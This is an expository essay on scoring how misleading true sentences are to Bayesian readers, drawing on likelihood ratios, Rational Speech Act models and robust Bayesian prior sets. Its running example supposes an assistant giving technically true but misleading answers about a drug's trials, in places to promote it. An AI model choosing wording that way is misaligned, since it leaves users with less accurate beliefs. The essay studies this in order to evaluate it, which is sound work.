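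Good acknowledges this limit. He calls the case in which each hypothesis fixes the probability of the evidence "a very special case", and writes that in general only a Bayesian will regard the ratio as meaningful. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) notes that most work on the law had covered only such simple hypotheses. It proposes extending the law to hypotheses that cover several possibilities, as those that arise in practice usually do.

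One way to extend the law without reintroducing priors is to give each hypothesis the highest likelihood among its states. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) supports this rule with the axiom that if evidence supports a hypothesis over a rival, it also supports any consequence of that hypothesis over the rival. The axiom doesn't fit how beliefs change. "Some trials found a benefit" is twice as likely for a mixed record as for a weak one, so it supports "mixed" over "weak". Since "mixed" implies "not weak", the axiom says the sentence also supports "not weak" over "weak". Yet reader B, who had expected a strong record, rightly became more confident that the record was weak. In the stopped trial, the highest likelihood is 1 for both hypotheses, so the rule gives a ratio of 1 and treats the sentence as neutral, although neither reader C nor reader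 D found it neutral.

The 2015 paper itself points out a further problem: these ratios do not multiply across pieces of evidence. Suppose T has one state and F has two, and a reader hears two independent reports. Both have a likelihood of 0.5 under T. In the first state of F their likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, and in the second they are 0.2 and 0.8. By the highest-likelihood rule, each report counts against T, with a ratio of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. But the likelihood of hearing both is 0.25 under T and 0.16 in either state of F, so together they count in favour of T. An evaluator who applied this rule sentence by sentence could therefore judge every sentence misleading in an answer that, as a whole, moves the reader toward the truth.

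### When no prior can reverse the direction

A hypothesis that covers several states can still gain or lose probability for every reader. The probability of T never falls, whatever the reader's prior, if and only if every state in T has a likelihood at least as high as that of every state in F.

If the condition holds, every likelihood in T is at least as high as every likelihood in F, so the average over T is at least as high as the average over F for any prior weights. The ratio is therefore at least 1. If the condition fails, some state in T has a lower likelihood than some state in F. A reader who gives half the probability to each of those two states will lower the probability of T. This still holds if the reader gives the other states a small enough share.

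Applied to "Some trials found a benefit", the condition gives a different result for each of three yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Likelihood if yes | Likelihoods if no | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record strong? | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3 | Falls for every reader |
| Is the record mixed? | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3 | Rises for every reader |
| Is the record weak? | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.6 | Depends on the prior |

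"Every reader" here excludes those already certain of the answer. If the record is weak, the sentence informs every reader about whether the record is strong and misleads every reader about whether it is mixed. An evaluator can reach both verdicts without knowing anything about readers' priors, but needs priors for the third question and therefore for a verdict on the sentence as a whole.

A single unlikely state in T or a single likely one in F breaks the condition, so adding detail to the list of states can only make it harder to meet. An evaluator might reasonably exclude states that no actual reader takes seriously, but this assumes something about readers' priors.

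When the states lie along a scale, one can cut the scale at any point and consider the probability that the truth lies above the cut. For an utterance never to lower that probability, whatever the cut and the prior, its likelihood must never fall as the state rises. Milgrom (1981) reached the strict version of this result in economics, in *Good News and Bad News*. He calls a signal good news if its likelihood increases with the state, bad news if it decreases, and neutral if it is constant. For instance, if a machine's failure rate is unknown, a period without a failure is good news about its reliability.

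Milgrom also compares signals, calling one more favourable than another if, for every prior that doesn't put all its probability on one state, the first signal leaves at least as much probability above every cut as the second does, and more above some. He proves that this holds exactly when, for every pair of states, the ratio of the higher state's likelihood to the lower state's is larger for the first signal than for the second. To show that the condition is necessary, he uses a reader who divides belief evenly between two states, much as in the proof above.

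The result is useful because it covers every prior, including some that nobody holds. In Milgrom's model of a share market, risk-averse investors price a share as if they gave extra probability to the outcomes in which they would be poor. Good news raises the share's expected return under any prior, so it does so under these adjusted probabilities too, even though they are not the investors' real beliefs, and the share price rises.

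"Some trials found a benefit" is neither good nor bad news about the drug, since its likelihood is highest for a mixed record, which is in the middle of the scale. The alternative answer, "The best trial found a large benefit", had likelihoods of 0.2 for a weak record, 0.2 for a mixed one and 0.3 for a strong one. Because these never fall as the record improves, the alternative cannot shift any reader's beliefs toward a weaker record. If the record is in fact weak, the alternative misleads every reader who has not ruled out a strong one.

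### True sentences taken at face value

A reader who takes a true sentence at face value rules out the states in which it is false and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the reader never loses confidence in the complete true state. If P is the reader's total prior probability for the states in which the sentence is true, then m is P × l*, and the change score is log2(P), which is zero or negative for any prior.

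Computer security has an equivalent theorem. Clarkson and colleagues' formula for an attacker's gain in accuracy subtracts the output's surprise given the real secret. If the program makes no random choices, the real secret determines the output, so this surprise is zero and the gain cannot be negative. In the later journal version, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) state that deterministic programs cannot produce misinformation.

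That result holds even for a dishonest program, provided the program is deterministic and the attacker knows its code. If it always reports the opposite of a secret bit, the attacker can invert the output. Clarkson and colleagues also consider a faulty password checker that gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Suppose the attacker who was wrongly 98% sure of password A tries it on this checker. Usually the checker rejects A, and the attacker gains almost 3 bits. One time in ten it accepts A, and the attacker loses slightly more than 3 bits, despite allowing for the fault.

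Both theorems are special cases of the all-priors condition in which T contains only the true state. If no false state makes a sentence more likely than the true state does, the sentence is not misleading about the complete state under any prior.

A true sentence can therefore mislead a Bayesian reader only if the reader is asking a question coarser than the full list of states or is drawing inferences from the speaker's choice of words. The stopped trial is an example of the first. If the drug works, reader C's probability for the complete truth doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain of one bit, but reader C loses 1.32 bits on the question of whether the drug works. "Some trials found a benefit" is an example of the second, since its literal content rules out none of the three states.

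For literal readers, the all-priors condition also identifies the sentences that are safe on a coarser question. A sentence has the same positive likelihood in every state where it is true and zero likelihood elsewhere, so it meets the condition exactly when it is true in every state in T (T implies the sentence) or false in every state in F (the sentence implies T). A true sentence of either kind cannot mislead any literal reader about T. "The drug halves the risk of a stroke" implies that the drug works, so it is safe. "The company stopped the trial early" neither implies that the drug works nor follows from it, so it misleads for some priors.

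### How often evidence favours a false hypothesis

Even good evidence sometimes favours a false hypothesis over the true one, but the chance of getting evidence that favours a particular false hypothesis by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Royall made this bound central to his approach.

The expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1, a fact Good credits to Turing. This expectation is a sum over the possible outcomes, in which each outcome's probability under the truth is multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the false hypothesis to its probability under the truth. The probabilities under the truth cancel, leaving the probabilities under the false hypothesis, which sum to 1 (or less, if some outcomes are impossible under the truth). If Good's die is actually fair, the factor in favour of "loaded" is 2 with probability 1/6 and 4/5 with probability 5/6, so the average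 is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Since the factor is never negative and averages at most 1, it cannot reach k more than 1/k of the time.

The probability that evidence favours a false hypothesis by a factor of k or more is often much lower than the general bound of 1/k. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a large-sample formula for the highest probability of such misleading evidence, Φ(−√(2 ln k)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a factor of 8 this is about 2%, compared with 12.5% from the general bound, and for a factor of 32 it is about 0.4%, compared with 3%. Even an experimenter who checks the data after every observation, and plans to stop as soon as they favour a false hypothesis by a factor of k, will succeed with a probability of at most 1/k.

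The same argument limits the change score for any reader, however many false states there are. The average of m / l* weights each possible value by l*, the probability of that sentence given the truth, so it equals the sum of the values of m. These are the probabilities the reader gave in advance to the different sentences, so they add up to at most 1. A reader with the right likelihoods therefore has at most one chance in eight of losing 3 bits or more, whatever the reader's prior. The faulty password checker comes close to this limit, with one chance in ten of a loss slightly above 3 bits.

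Pruss (2012) draws a related conclusion about the long run. A Bayesian with correct likelihoods may never become confident of the truth, since the experiments might get less and less discriminating, but their probability for the truth cannot be certain to shrink to zero.

The bound limits how often chance misleads a listener who uses the right likelihoods. That requirement is the weak point when judging utterances, because a speaker can select what to report without the listener knowing. Suppose a speaker rolls a fair die 30 times and reports only the sixes, and the listener believes those were the only rolls. Each report is true, and each doubles the listener's odds that the die is loaded. Three sixes multiply the odds by 8, and the chance of rolling at least three is about 90%, far above the 12.5% that the bound would allow.

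The bound also applies to a hypothesis chosen before the evidence comes in. If a fair lottery draws one of a thousand numbers and 417 wins, the result favours "the organisers rigged the draw for 417" over "the draw was fair" by a factor of 1,000. Some hypothesis of this kind will be favoured by the same factor whichever number wins. A reader who suspected cheating but had no idea which number the cheats would choose should be no more suspicious after the draw, because the average likelihood of 417 over all the rigged draws is one in a thousand, the same as in a fair draw. The rule that uses the highest likelihood would instead count the result of every fair lottery as strong evidence of cheating.

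### Whether the ratio measures misleadingness

For a question with two states, the likelihood ratio could serve as the score, without reference to the reader. The ratio gives the direction of the update and also ranks sentences. If one true sentence favours the false state by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 2, every uncertain reader will end up less accurate after hearing the first than after hearing the second. The ratio would also be correct for every reader, whereas a change score calculated from the wrong prior would give the wrong size for the change.

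The likelihood ratio leaves out what the reader ends up believing. Suppose a test detects a disease in 95% of those who have it and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of those who don't. A healthy person is truthfully told, "Your test was positive." The likelihood ratio is 19 in favour of the disease. If the person previously put the chance of having it at one in a thousand, they now put it at about 1.9%, and the change score is 0.03 bits. If they previously put it at one in two, they now put it at 95%, and the change score is 3.3 bits. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but it would be odd to call the two readers equally misled.

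A likelihoodist would reply that the laboratory gave both people the same evidence and had no part in their differing prior beliefs. On this view, a score for an utterance should cover only what the utterance contributed, and readers can supply their own priors. Although Good was a Bayesian, he saw the practical appeal of separating the two. He pointed out that the initial probability of an accused person's guilt depends on whether one starts from everyone in the world or only the people of the town where the crime took place. Two jurors who start from different populations can still agree about the weight of a new piece of evidence.

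He also argued against measures that depend on the prior in other ways. If one measures support by the rise in probability, going from 1/2 to 3/4 counts the same as going from 3/4 to 1, but the same rise from 0.9 would end at an impossible 1.15. He thought a similar objection applied to the ratio of posterior to prior and to its logarithm, which is the change score with its sign reversed. Nobody who starts at 0.9 can double their probability for the truth. This objection has some force against a measure of evidence. But the ceiling is accurate for a measure of what happened to a reader, since someone who already gives the truth 0.9 has only 0.15 bits left to gain.

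The Bayesian reply to the likelihoodist is that misleading people means making their beliefs less accurate, and no one can work out a belief from a likelihood ratio alone. Gandenberger (2014) makes a general case of this kind in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, arguing that an adequate method for science must provide good norms for committing oneself to hypotheses. He sets out minimal requirements for such a norm and proves that no norm based purely on likelihoods meets them. Tokhadze (2022) disputes this in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, arguing that a broadly likelihoodist approach can guide comparative beliefs even without well-grounded priors. But an evaluator who wants to know how much harm a sentence did needs more than a comparison, since a likelihood ratio such as the laboratory's 19 is compatible with almost any posterior.

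The likelihoodist position is therefore strongest when an evaluator is choosing between two sentences on a yes-or-no question. With three or more states, even the direction of a reader's update can be a poor guide to the harm. When the record is weak, "The best trial found a large benefit" misleads every reader who has not ruled out a strong record, while "Some trials found a benefit" misleads only some readers. But reader A, who doubted the drug, loses more from the second sentence (0.34 bits) than from the first (0.14 bits). Likelihoods can still put an upper bound on any reader's loss, so they are useful as a worst-case score, but a given reader may lose far less than the bound.

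A likelihoodist also needs likelihoods that different people can agree on. In Good's die example, the hypotheses determine them, since a fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing on six. But the hypothesis "the trial record is weak" doesn't specify the probability that an assistant will answer, "Some trials found a benefit." Readers have to estimate that probability from what they think of the assistant, and if they also use their own beliefs about the drug, the likelihoods will vary with the prior too.

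## Readers who reason about the speaker: why the likelihood can depend on the prior

In the drug example, every reader used the same likelihoods for the assistant's sentence. When readers instead work out the likelihoods by asking why the assistant chose those words, the prior enters both the likelihood and its usual place in Bayes' rule. The same sentence can then move two readers in opposite directions, even when the question has only two possible answers.

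### The Rational Speech Act model

The most influential model of this kind of reasoning is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, informative and brief, and use that expectation to draw conclusions from what a speaker chose to say. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model's three layers.

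The first layer is a literal reader, who takes the sentence at face value and only rules out the states in which it is false. The second is a speaker who knows the true state and imagines talking to the literal reader. The speaker values a sentence u in state s at

value(u, s) = ln(literal reader's probability for s after u) − cost(u)

The cost usually stands for length or effort. The speaker says u with probability proportional to exp(α × value(u, s)), where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best sentence. The third layer is the pragmatic reader, who applies Bayes' rule with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihoods.

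The likelihood depends on the prior through the first layer, the literal reader. What this reader believes after a sentence depends on what they believed before it, and the speaker chooses words accordingly. If the literal reader already expects the truth, a vague sentence works almost as well as a precise one, so the speaker uses vague sentences more often.

### "Some" when the truth is "all"

Suppose every trial of a drug found a benefit, but the assistant says only, "Some trials found a benefit." The reader knows that at least one trial found a benefit, which leaves two states, "all" and "some but not all". The assistant could also have said, "All trials found a benefit." Neither sentence has a cost, and α is 1, so the speaker uses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal reader would give the true state after reading it.

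Let p be the reader's prior for "all". If all the trials found a benefit, the literal reader gives the truth a probability of p after "some" and 1 after "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability p / (1 + p). If only some trials did, "some" is the only true sentence available, and its likelihood is 1. Bayes' rule gives

posterior of "all" = [p × p / (1 + p)] / [p × p / (1 + p) + (1 − p)] = p²

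The last step multiplies the top and bottom by 1 + p, which turns the bottom into p² + (1 − p²), or 1. The change score is therefore log2(p / p²), or log2(1/p).

| Prior for "all" | Likelihood of "some" if all did | Likelihood ratio against "all" | Posterior for "all" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.01 | 3.3 |

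The reader who least expected a perfect record treats "some" as the strongest evidence against it. That reader thinks "some" would be a very poor way to report that all the trials succeeded, so a helpful speaker would almost certainly have said "all". If all three readers had used the even-handed reader's likelihood ratio of 3, their losses would have ranged from 0.26 to 1.49 bits. When the likelihood varies with the prior, the losses range from 0.15 to 3.3 bits.

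The direction is the same for every reader, because the ratio against "all" is 1 + 1/p, which is always above 1. For other values of α the ratio is 1 + 1/p^α, so the direction still holds, but the size can change a lot. With α at 3, the reader who started at 0.1 loses 9.8 bits instead of 3.3. A perfectly rational speaker would never say "some" when "all" was true, which would make the loss infinite. According to Scontras and colleagues, α generally has no direct theoretical interpretation, and most published models set it somewhere between 0 and 20. An evaluator who relies on the size of the score therefore needs a reason for their choice of α.

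The reader who started at 0.9 still thinks all the trials probably found a benefit, even though the assistant's wording suggests otherwise. Scontras and colleagues separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the prior by comparing the reader's beliefs with what the same reader would have believed from a literal reading. Here the literal reading leaves the probability at 0.9, so the fall to 0.81 comes entirely from reasoning about the speaker.

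### When the prior reverses the direction

Suppose Mary and Peter are a couple who usually go out together. Someone asks which of their friends came to a show, and a well-informed speaker answers, "Mary came." Listeners normally take this to mean that only Mary came. But *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) shows that in the basic RSA model, the answer can make it more likely that Peter came too.

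Instead of "Mary came", the speaker could say "Mary and Peter came" or "Mary came, but not Peter". If the second of these takes more effort to say, the speaker has more reason to use the short answer when Mary came alone, so the short answer is evidence that Peter didn't come. The prior can outweigh this effect. If everyone expects Peter to be wherever Mary is, a literal reader who hears "Mary came" will assume that he came too. The short answer is then far better for reporting that both came than for reporting that Mary came alone.

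Let p be the prior probability that Peter came, given that Mary did. Cremers and colleagues prove that "Mary came" raises this probability if and only if

ln(p / (1 − p)) > cost("Mary, but not Peter") − cost("Mary and Peter")

The proof compares the likelihood of the short answer in two cases. If both Mary and Peter came, the likelihood is an increasing function of the sum of ln p and the cost of "Mary and Peter". If Mary came alone, it is the same function of the sum of ln(1 − p) and the cost of "Mary, but not Peter". The first likelihood is therefore larger exactly when the first sum is larger, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition. The condition doesn't contain α, so making the speaker more rational doesn't change it.

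In one of their illustrations, the costs are 0.5 and 1, α is 3, and the direction reverses at a prior of about 0.62. The model gives the following results for a reader with a prior below that value and a reader with a prior above it.

| Prior that Peter came | Likelihood of "Mary came" if both came | Likelihood if Mary came alone | Posterior that Peter came | Change score if Mary came alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
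| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.33 | −0.41 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.997 | +5.1 bits |

The same true sentence informs one reader and badly misleads the other, even though there are only two states. With fixed likelihoods, the prior could not change the sign of the score in the two-state case. That guarantee fails if each reader has different likelihoods, and so does the more general condition for a direction that holds under every prior.

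The guarantee for "some" and "all" also depends on the list of sentences the speaker could have used. If the assistant could have said "Some but not all trials found a benefit", at an utterance cost of 1, then "some" would make "all" more probable for any reader who already gave "all" a probability above 73%. Cremers and colleagues point out that several earlier tests of RSA models left such sentences out, which is equivalent to giving them an infinite cost and hides the problem. Their participants used such sentences readily. An evaluator therefore has to justify the list of alternative sentences as well as the list of states.

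### Whether people show the reversal

Cremers and colleagues tested the prediction with a story about Alex, who can buy a sandwich alone or a deal that adds soup. They varied the price of the deal from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved only a dollar. Participants first used a slider to estimate how likely Alex was to order the soup if she ordered the sandwich. Their answers averaged 70% and covered the whole scale, so many participants had priors high enough for the basic model to predict a reversal.

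One group (222 people after exclusions) then read what Alex said when someone asked what she had ordered, and judged again how likely it was that she had ordered the soup. Their first estimate stayed on the screen, so they could easily place the second one above or below it. Of the 147 who read the answer "The sandwich", only 15 gave a higher probability than before. These increases were more common among people with low priors. Random error would produce that pattern, whereas the model predicts the opposite.

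The other group, 224 people, learned what Alex had ordered and typed what they thought she would say. None of the 72 people who learned that she had bought both items wrote an answer that mentioned only the sandwich. When she had bought only the sandwich, people who had expected her to order the soup were somewhat more likely to rule it out explicitly, for instance with "just the sandwich". The effect was small, but the model predicts it. The prior therefore influenced the choice of words, but it never made an answer that mentioned only the sandwich suggest that she had bought both items.

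Readers' inferences also didn't match how speakers answered. Since nobody used "the sandwich" to report both items, a reader who knew how people answer should have almost ruled out the soup, whatever their prior. Instead, each extra percentage point in a reader's prior added about half a point to the posterior. A misleadingness score needs the likelihoods readers actually use, even when these are wrong, so an evaluator can't just count how often speakers say something.

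Cremers and colleagues compared nine models on the combined data. One of the two best-fitting models treats "Mary came" as ambiguous between its plain meaning and "only Mary came". A speaker who wants to answer the whole question avoids the sentence if Peter came too, because it would be false on the second meaning. A speaker who only cares whether Mary came is equally likely to use it whether or not Peter came. A reader who isn't sure which question the speaker is answering will therefore lower the probability that Peter came or leave it unchanged, whatever the prior.

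This model scored 492 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, compared with 659 for the basic RSA model. It still fit better when the researchers required the two longer answers to have equal utterance costs, a reasonable constraint because participants typed about 36 characters for each. The results support treating the direction as safe for answers of this kind, although the size still varies with the prior. However, they come from one scenario in written English, where readers can't hear which word a speaker stresses.

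### Readers who doubt what the speaker assumed

Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, had already found that the basic model exaggerates the effect of the prior. Their main example is "Some of the marbles sank", said by someone who saw 15 marbles thrown into a pool. Almost everyone expects all the marbles to sink. In the basic model, a strong enough expectation outweighs the suggestion of "not all", just as p² stays close to 1 when p does. But people who hear the sentence usually conclude that some marbles floated.

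In their first experiment, 60 people estimated how many objects would be affected in 90 different events, from sinking marbles to breaking cups. Two further groups of 120 read the same descriptions with a witness's remark added. After a remark with "some", a rise of one percentage point in the prior for "all" raised the posterior by only 0.06 points. When the witness instead said something uninformative, such as "Typical", participants' answers closely followed the prior, so they hadn't simply ignored what they knew about the events.

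To explain this, Degen and colleagues suppose that an odd remark makes readers doubt their background assumptions. The marbles might be hollow, for example, and the speaker might assume the listener knows. In their model, the world is either normal, with the usual prior, or "wonky", with a uniform prior over the number of marbles that sank. The reader works out how likely the speaker would be to use the sentence in each case, then jointly infers how many marbles sank and whether the world is wonky.

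In the two-sentence example, take the reader who gives "all" a probability of 0.9, and suppose there is an even chance that the situation is wonky, in which case "all" has a probability of 0.5. After hearing "some", the reader gives "all" a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.81 in the basic model. The probability that the situation is wonky rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

When Degen and colleagues fitted their model to the data, the average squared error in the predicted number of objects fell from 14.53 to 2.15. The best fit gave wonkiness a prior probability of 0.5. In a final experiment, 60 people judged whether the objects were normal, and their answers roughly followed the model's predictions. "Some" made the objects seem odd when the event was initially very unlikely, and also when it was almost certain to affect every object.

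Cremers and colleagues object that the fitted model doesn't use the prior that the researchers measured. If a reader gives the normal and the wonky situation equal weight, the prior for "all" in the example is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, rather than 0.9. People would have to ignore the wonky situation when they reported their expectations, even though they considered it 50% likely, and then take it into account as soon as someone spoke. Cremers and colleagues find this implausible, and suggest that the extra parameter may instead measure how far people neglect their prior knowledge.

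The objection matters for scoring. If all the trials did find a benefit, the reader in the example has lost 0.86 bits measured from the reported prior of 0.9, but only 0.49 bits measured from the prior of 0.7 used in the calculation. An evaluator who elicits priors with a survey and then simulates readers with the wonky model would mix the two priors.

The even prior in the wonky situation also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Cremers and colleagues calculate that, if "some" is true, the even prior gives "all" a probability of 1/15 when the question is how many marbles sank, 1/2 when it is whether all of them sank, and about 1/33,000 when it is which ones sank. They also found that the model does not always prevent the reversal, which reappears for priors between 0.57 and 0.95 when the probability of wonkiness is low and the difference in costs is small.

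Readers may also respond to an odd remark by doubting the speaker's judgment. In *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, He and Kaiser compare models in which the reader revises assumptions about the shared background, the speaker's rationality, or both.

### The reader's own prior and the one the speaker assumes

The basic RSA model uses one prior to represent both what the reader believes and what the reader thinks the speaker expects an audience to believe. These can differ, as when a patient who privately doubts a drug thinks the assistant is writing for people with no opinion about it.

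Let p be the reader's own prior for "all", and let q be the prior that the reader thinks the speaker assumes. The speaker's choice of words depends only on q, so in the two-sentence example

likelihood ratio against "all" = 1 + 1/q

The reader's own prior p no longer appears in the ratio. If every reader thinks that the speaker assumed an even prior, the ratio is 3 for all of them, and their own priors affect only where the update starts. The results for fixed likelihoods therefore apply again, including the rule that the prior can't reverse the direction of the update when there are two states.

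In the story about Mary and Peter, q alone determines whether the answer raises or lowers a reader's probability that Peter came. Suppose one reader privately thinks there is a 10% chance that Peter came, perhaps because the couple have just quarrelled, but believes that the speaker assumes a 90% chance. With the same costs as before, "Mary came" raises this reader's probability from 10% to 81%. A second reader thinks there is a 90% chance but believes that the speaker assumes a 50% chance. The same answer lowers this reader's probability to 82%. A survey that measured only the readers' own priors would put both on the wrong side of the dividing line.

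The experiments that first made the RSA model popular kept the two priors separate in this way. In the game that Scontras and colleagues use to introduce the model, a speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The literal reader has an even prior over the three objects. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, but one who means the blue circle says it only a third of the time, because "circle" would identify that object exactly. "Blue" therefore favours the square over the circle by 3 to 2 for every pragmatic reader. A reader who strongly expected the circle may still choose it, but with less confidence than if they had taken "blue" literally.

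Cremers and colleagues propose a similar change to the wonky-worlds model. Their reader keeps the measured prior and is uncertain only about what the speaker assumes, so the likelihood becomes an average over the speaker's possible assumptions. These include the reader's own prior, so the likelihood still depends on p unless the reader gives that possibility no weight. When they fitted the model to the lunch data, all the weight went to the even prior, making the likelihoods identical for every reader. At 561, this model fitted better than the basic one but clearly worse than the original wonky-worlds model, so the result offers only limited support for treating q as the same for everyone.

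An evaluator who separates the priors still has to find q, which is the reader's belief about what the speaker assumes and may differ from what the speaker really assumes. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, observe that people in real conversations usually don't share a prior and may be mistaken about each other's. If people tend to think that others see things as they do, q will rise and fall with p, and the likelihood ratio will vary across the audience again. Separating the priors is most useful when all readers can learn what the speaker takes for granted from something public, such as the wording of the question.

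Some vague words have an effect that doesn't depend on q. Égré and colleagues treat "around 20" as meaning "within some distance of 20", and the literal reader doesn't know the distance. A number close to 20 falls within more of the possible ranges than a number further away. If the reader considers every distance from 0 to 20 equally likely, the phrase multiplies the odds of exactly 20 against 10 by 21/11, or about 1.9, whatever the reader expected before. The reader gets these likelihoods from uncertainty about what the word means, without having to ask why the speaker chose it.

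### Weak arguments that backfire

Even readers with the same prior can change their beliefs in opposite directions if they disagree about what the speaker wants. If a prosecutor calls a single witness who offers only circumstantial evidence, a juror may become less convinced of the defendant's guilt. The testimony points towards guilt, but a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

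Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model the effect with an RSA speaker who wants both to be truthful and to raise the literal reader's probability for a favoured conclusion. A parameter β sets the strength of the second aim. When β is zero and the speaker can only show true evidence, the reader takes that evidence at face value. As β grows, the reader increasingly expects the strongest evidence available and treats anything weaker as a sign that nothing stronger exists.

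They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may reveal one stick. The judge knows all this.

Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the average is above five inches starts at about 47%, below half because an exact tie is possible. A judge who thinks the contestant picked a stick at random should raise it to 54%. A judge who thinks the contestant always shows the longest stick learns that none of the five is longer than six inches, and should lower it to about 3%. If the average really is above five inches, the first judge has gained 0.2 bits and the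 second has lost 4.1, even though both had the same prior and saw the same true evidence.

The experiment had 723 participants. They first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. Then, acting as judges, they saw a single stick and marked their belief on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant who had shown it. In the first stage, 485 participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When this group saw a weak stick, only one inch beyond the midpoint, their average answer was 34.7, so the evidence backfired. The other 238 participants averaged 50.1, almost exactly neutral. An earlier sample of 708 people gave a similar result, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest stick.

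Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's expectations rather than manipulating them, so another difference between the groups could explain the result. Participants always considered the contestants' choices before judging, which may have encouraged them to think about strategy. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because the two groups did about equally well on several consistency checks. The best-fitting model classified nearly everyone in the first group as pragmatic readers and most of the second group as literal readers.

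The effect of the assistant's answer about the drug can change in the same way. Suppose a reader believes the assistant is promoting the drug and would use the most flattering phrase it could defend. That reader might give "Some trials found a benefit" a probability of 0.05 if the record is strong, 0.3 if it is mixed and 0.8 if it is weak. The sentence is now most likely when the record is weak, so it moves readers with this view of the assistant towards the truth, whatever their prior. Reader A, who doubted the drug, lost 0.34 bits when treating the assistant as neutral but gains 0.83 bits after becoming suspicious of it.

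## Sets of priors and the range of scores they produce

An evaluator might know from a survey that readers give a mixed record a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, but not where any particular reader falls in that range. The evaluator can score the utterance for every prior that fits the survey and report the lowest and highest scores. If both are positive, the utterance misleads every reader whose prior is in the set, so the evaluator can call it misleading without knowing anyone's exact prior.

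Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Sivaganesan's *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993) credits Good with the idea that prior information is usually too vague for a single prior to express. In 1973 Peter Huber worked out the range of posterior probabilities for one kind of set of priors, and in 1984 Berger laid the foundations of the general approach.

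### Choosing the set

The best-known set is the *contamination class*. It contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × reference prior + ε × q

where the reference prior is the evaluator's best guess and q can be any prior at all. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error that the evaluator thinks possible in the best guess. A prior belongs to the class exactly when it gives every state at least 1 − ε times its reference probability. With reader A's prior (0.2 strong, 0.4 mixed, 0.4 weak) as the reference and ε at 0.1, the probability of a strong record can range from 0.18 to 0.28, and the other two from 0.36 to 0.46.

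These limits are lopsided. A reader in the class can give a state more than one chance in ten when its probability under the reference prior is one in a thousand. But no reader in the class can come close to ruling out a state that is fairly likely under the reference prior. The class therefore suits an audience that may hold extra suspicions better than one in which some people have already dismissed the truth.

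An evaluator can narrow the class by restricting the contamination q. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) allows only contaminations with a single peak. For the drug, this would exclude a contamination that puts half its weight on a strong record and half on a weak one.

The evaluator can also limit each state's probability directly, for example to within 10 percentage points of reader A's. This treats a 10-point error as equally plausible for likely and unlikely states. The evaluator can instead limit the odds, by assuming that each reader's odds between any two states are within some factor, such as 2, of the reference odds. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes such sets as density ratio classes. They allow only small absolute errors in the probabilities of unlikely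 states, and if the reference prior gives a state zero probability, every reader's prior does too.

An evaluator can also fix the total probability of certain groups of states and leave open how it is divided within each group. Statisticians usually do this with quantiles, for example by fixing the value that a reader thinks the truth has a 25% chance of exceeding. An evaluator who asked readers only "How likely is it that the record is strong?" would get such a set of priors, with no assumption about how readers divide the remaining probability between mixed and weak.

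The table gives the results for the answer "Some trials found a benefit", which has a likelihood of 0.1 if the record is strong, 0.6 if it is mixed and 0.3 if it is weak. The record is in fact weak, and reader A's own score is +0.34 bits.

| Set of priors around reader A's | Lowest m | Highest m | Range of change scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination class, ε = 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.402 | +0.23 to +0.42 bits |
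| Each probability within 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.430 | +0.14 to +0.52 bits |
| All odds within a factor of 2 | 0.325 | 0.443 | +0.12 to +0.56 bits |
| Only "strong" fixed, at 0.2 | 0.260 | 0.500 | −0.21 to +0.74 bits |

The sentence misleads every reader in the first three sets. In the last set, whether it misleads a reader depends on how they divide the remaining 0.8 between mixed and weak.

### Why it is enough to check the corners

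All these sets contain infinitely many priors, but the evaluator needs to score only a few of them. The change score is log2(m / l*), and with fixed likelihoods only m varies from reader to reader. Since m is a sum of prior × likelihood, it is linear in the prior, so the m of an even mixture of two priors is halfway between their values of m. The m of any other mixture of the two also lies between those values.

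The sets are also *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two members is a member too. Every prior in such a set is a mixture of its corners, the members that are not mixtures of others. The highest and lowest values of m therefore occur at corners, and so do the highest and lowest change scores, because the logarithm rises with m.

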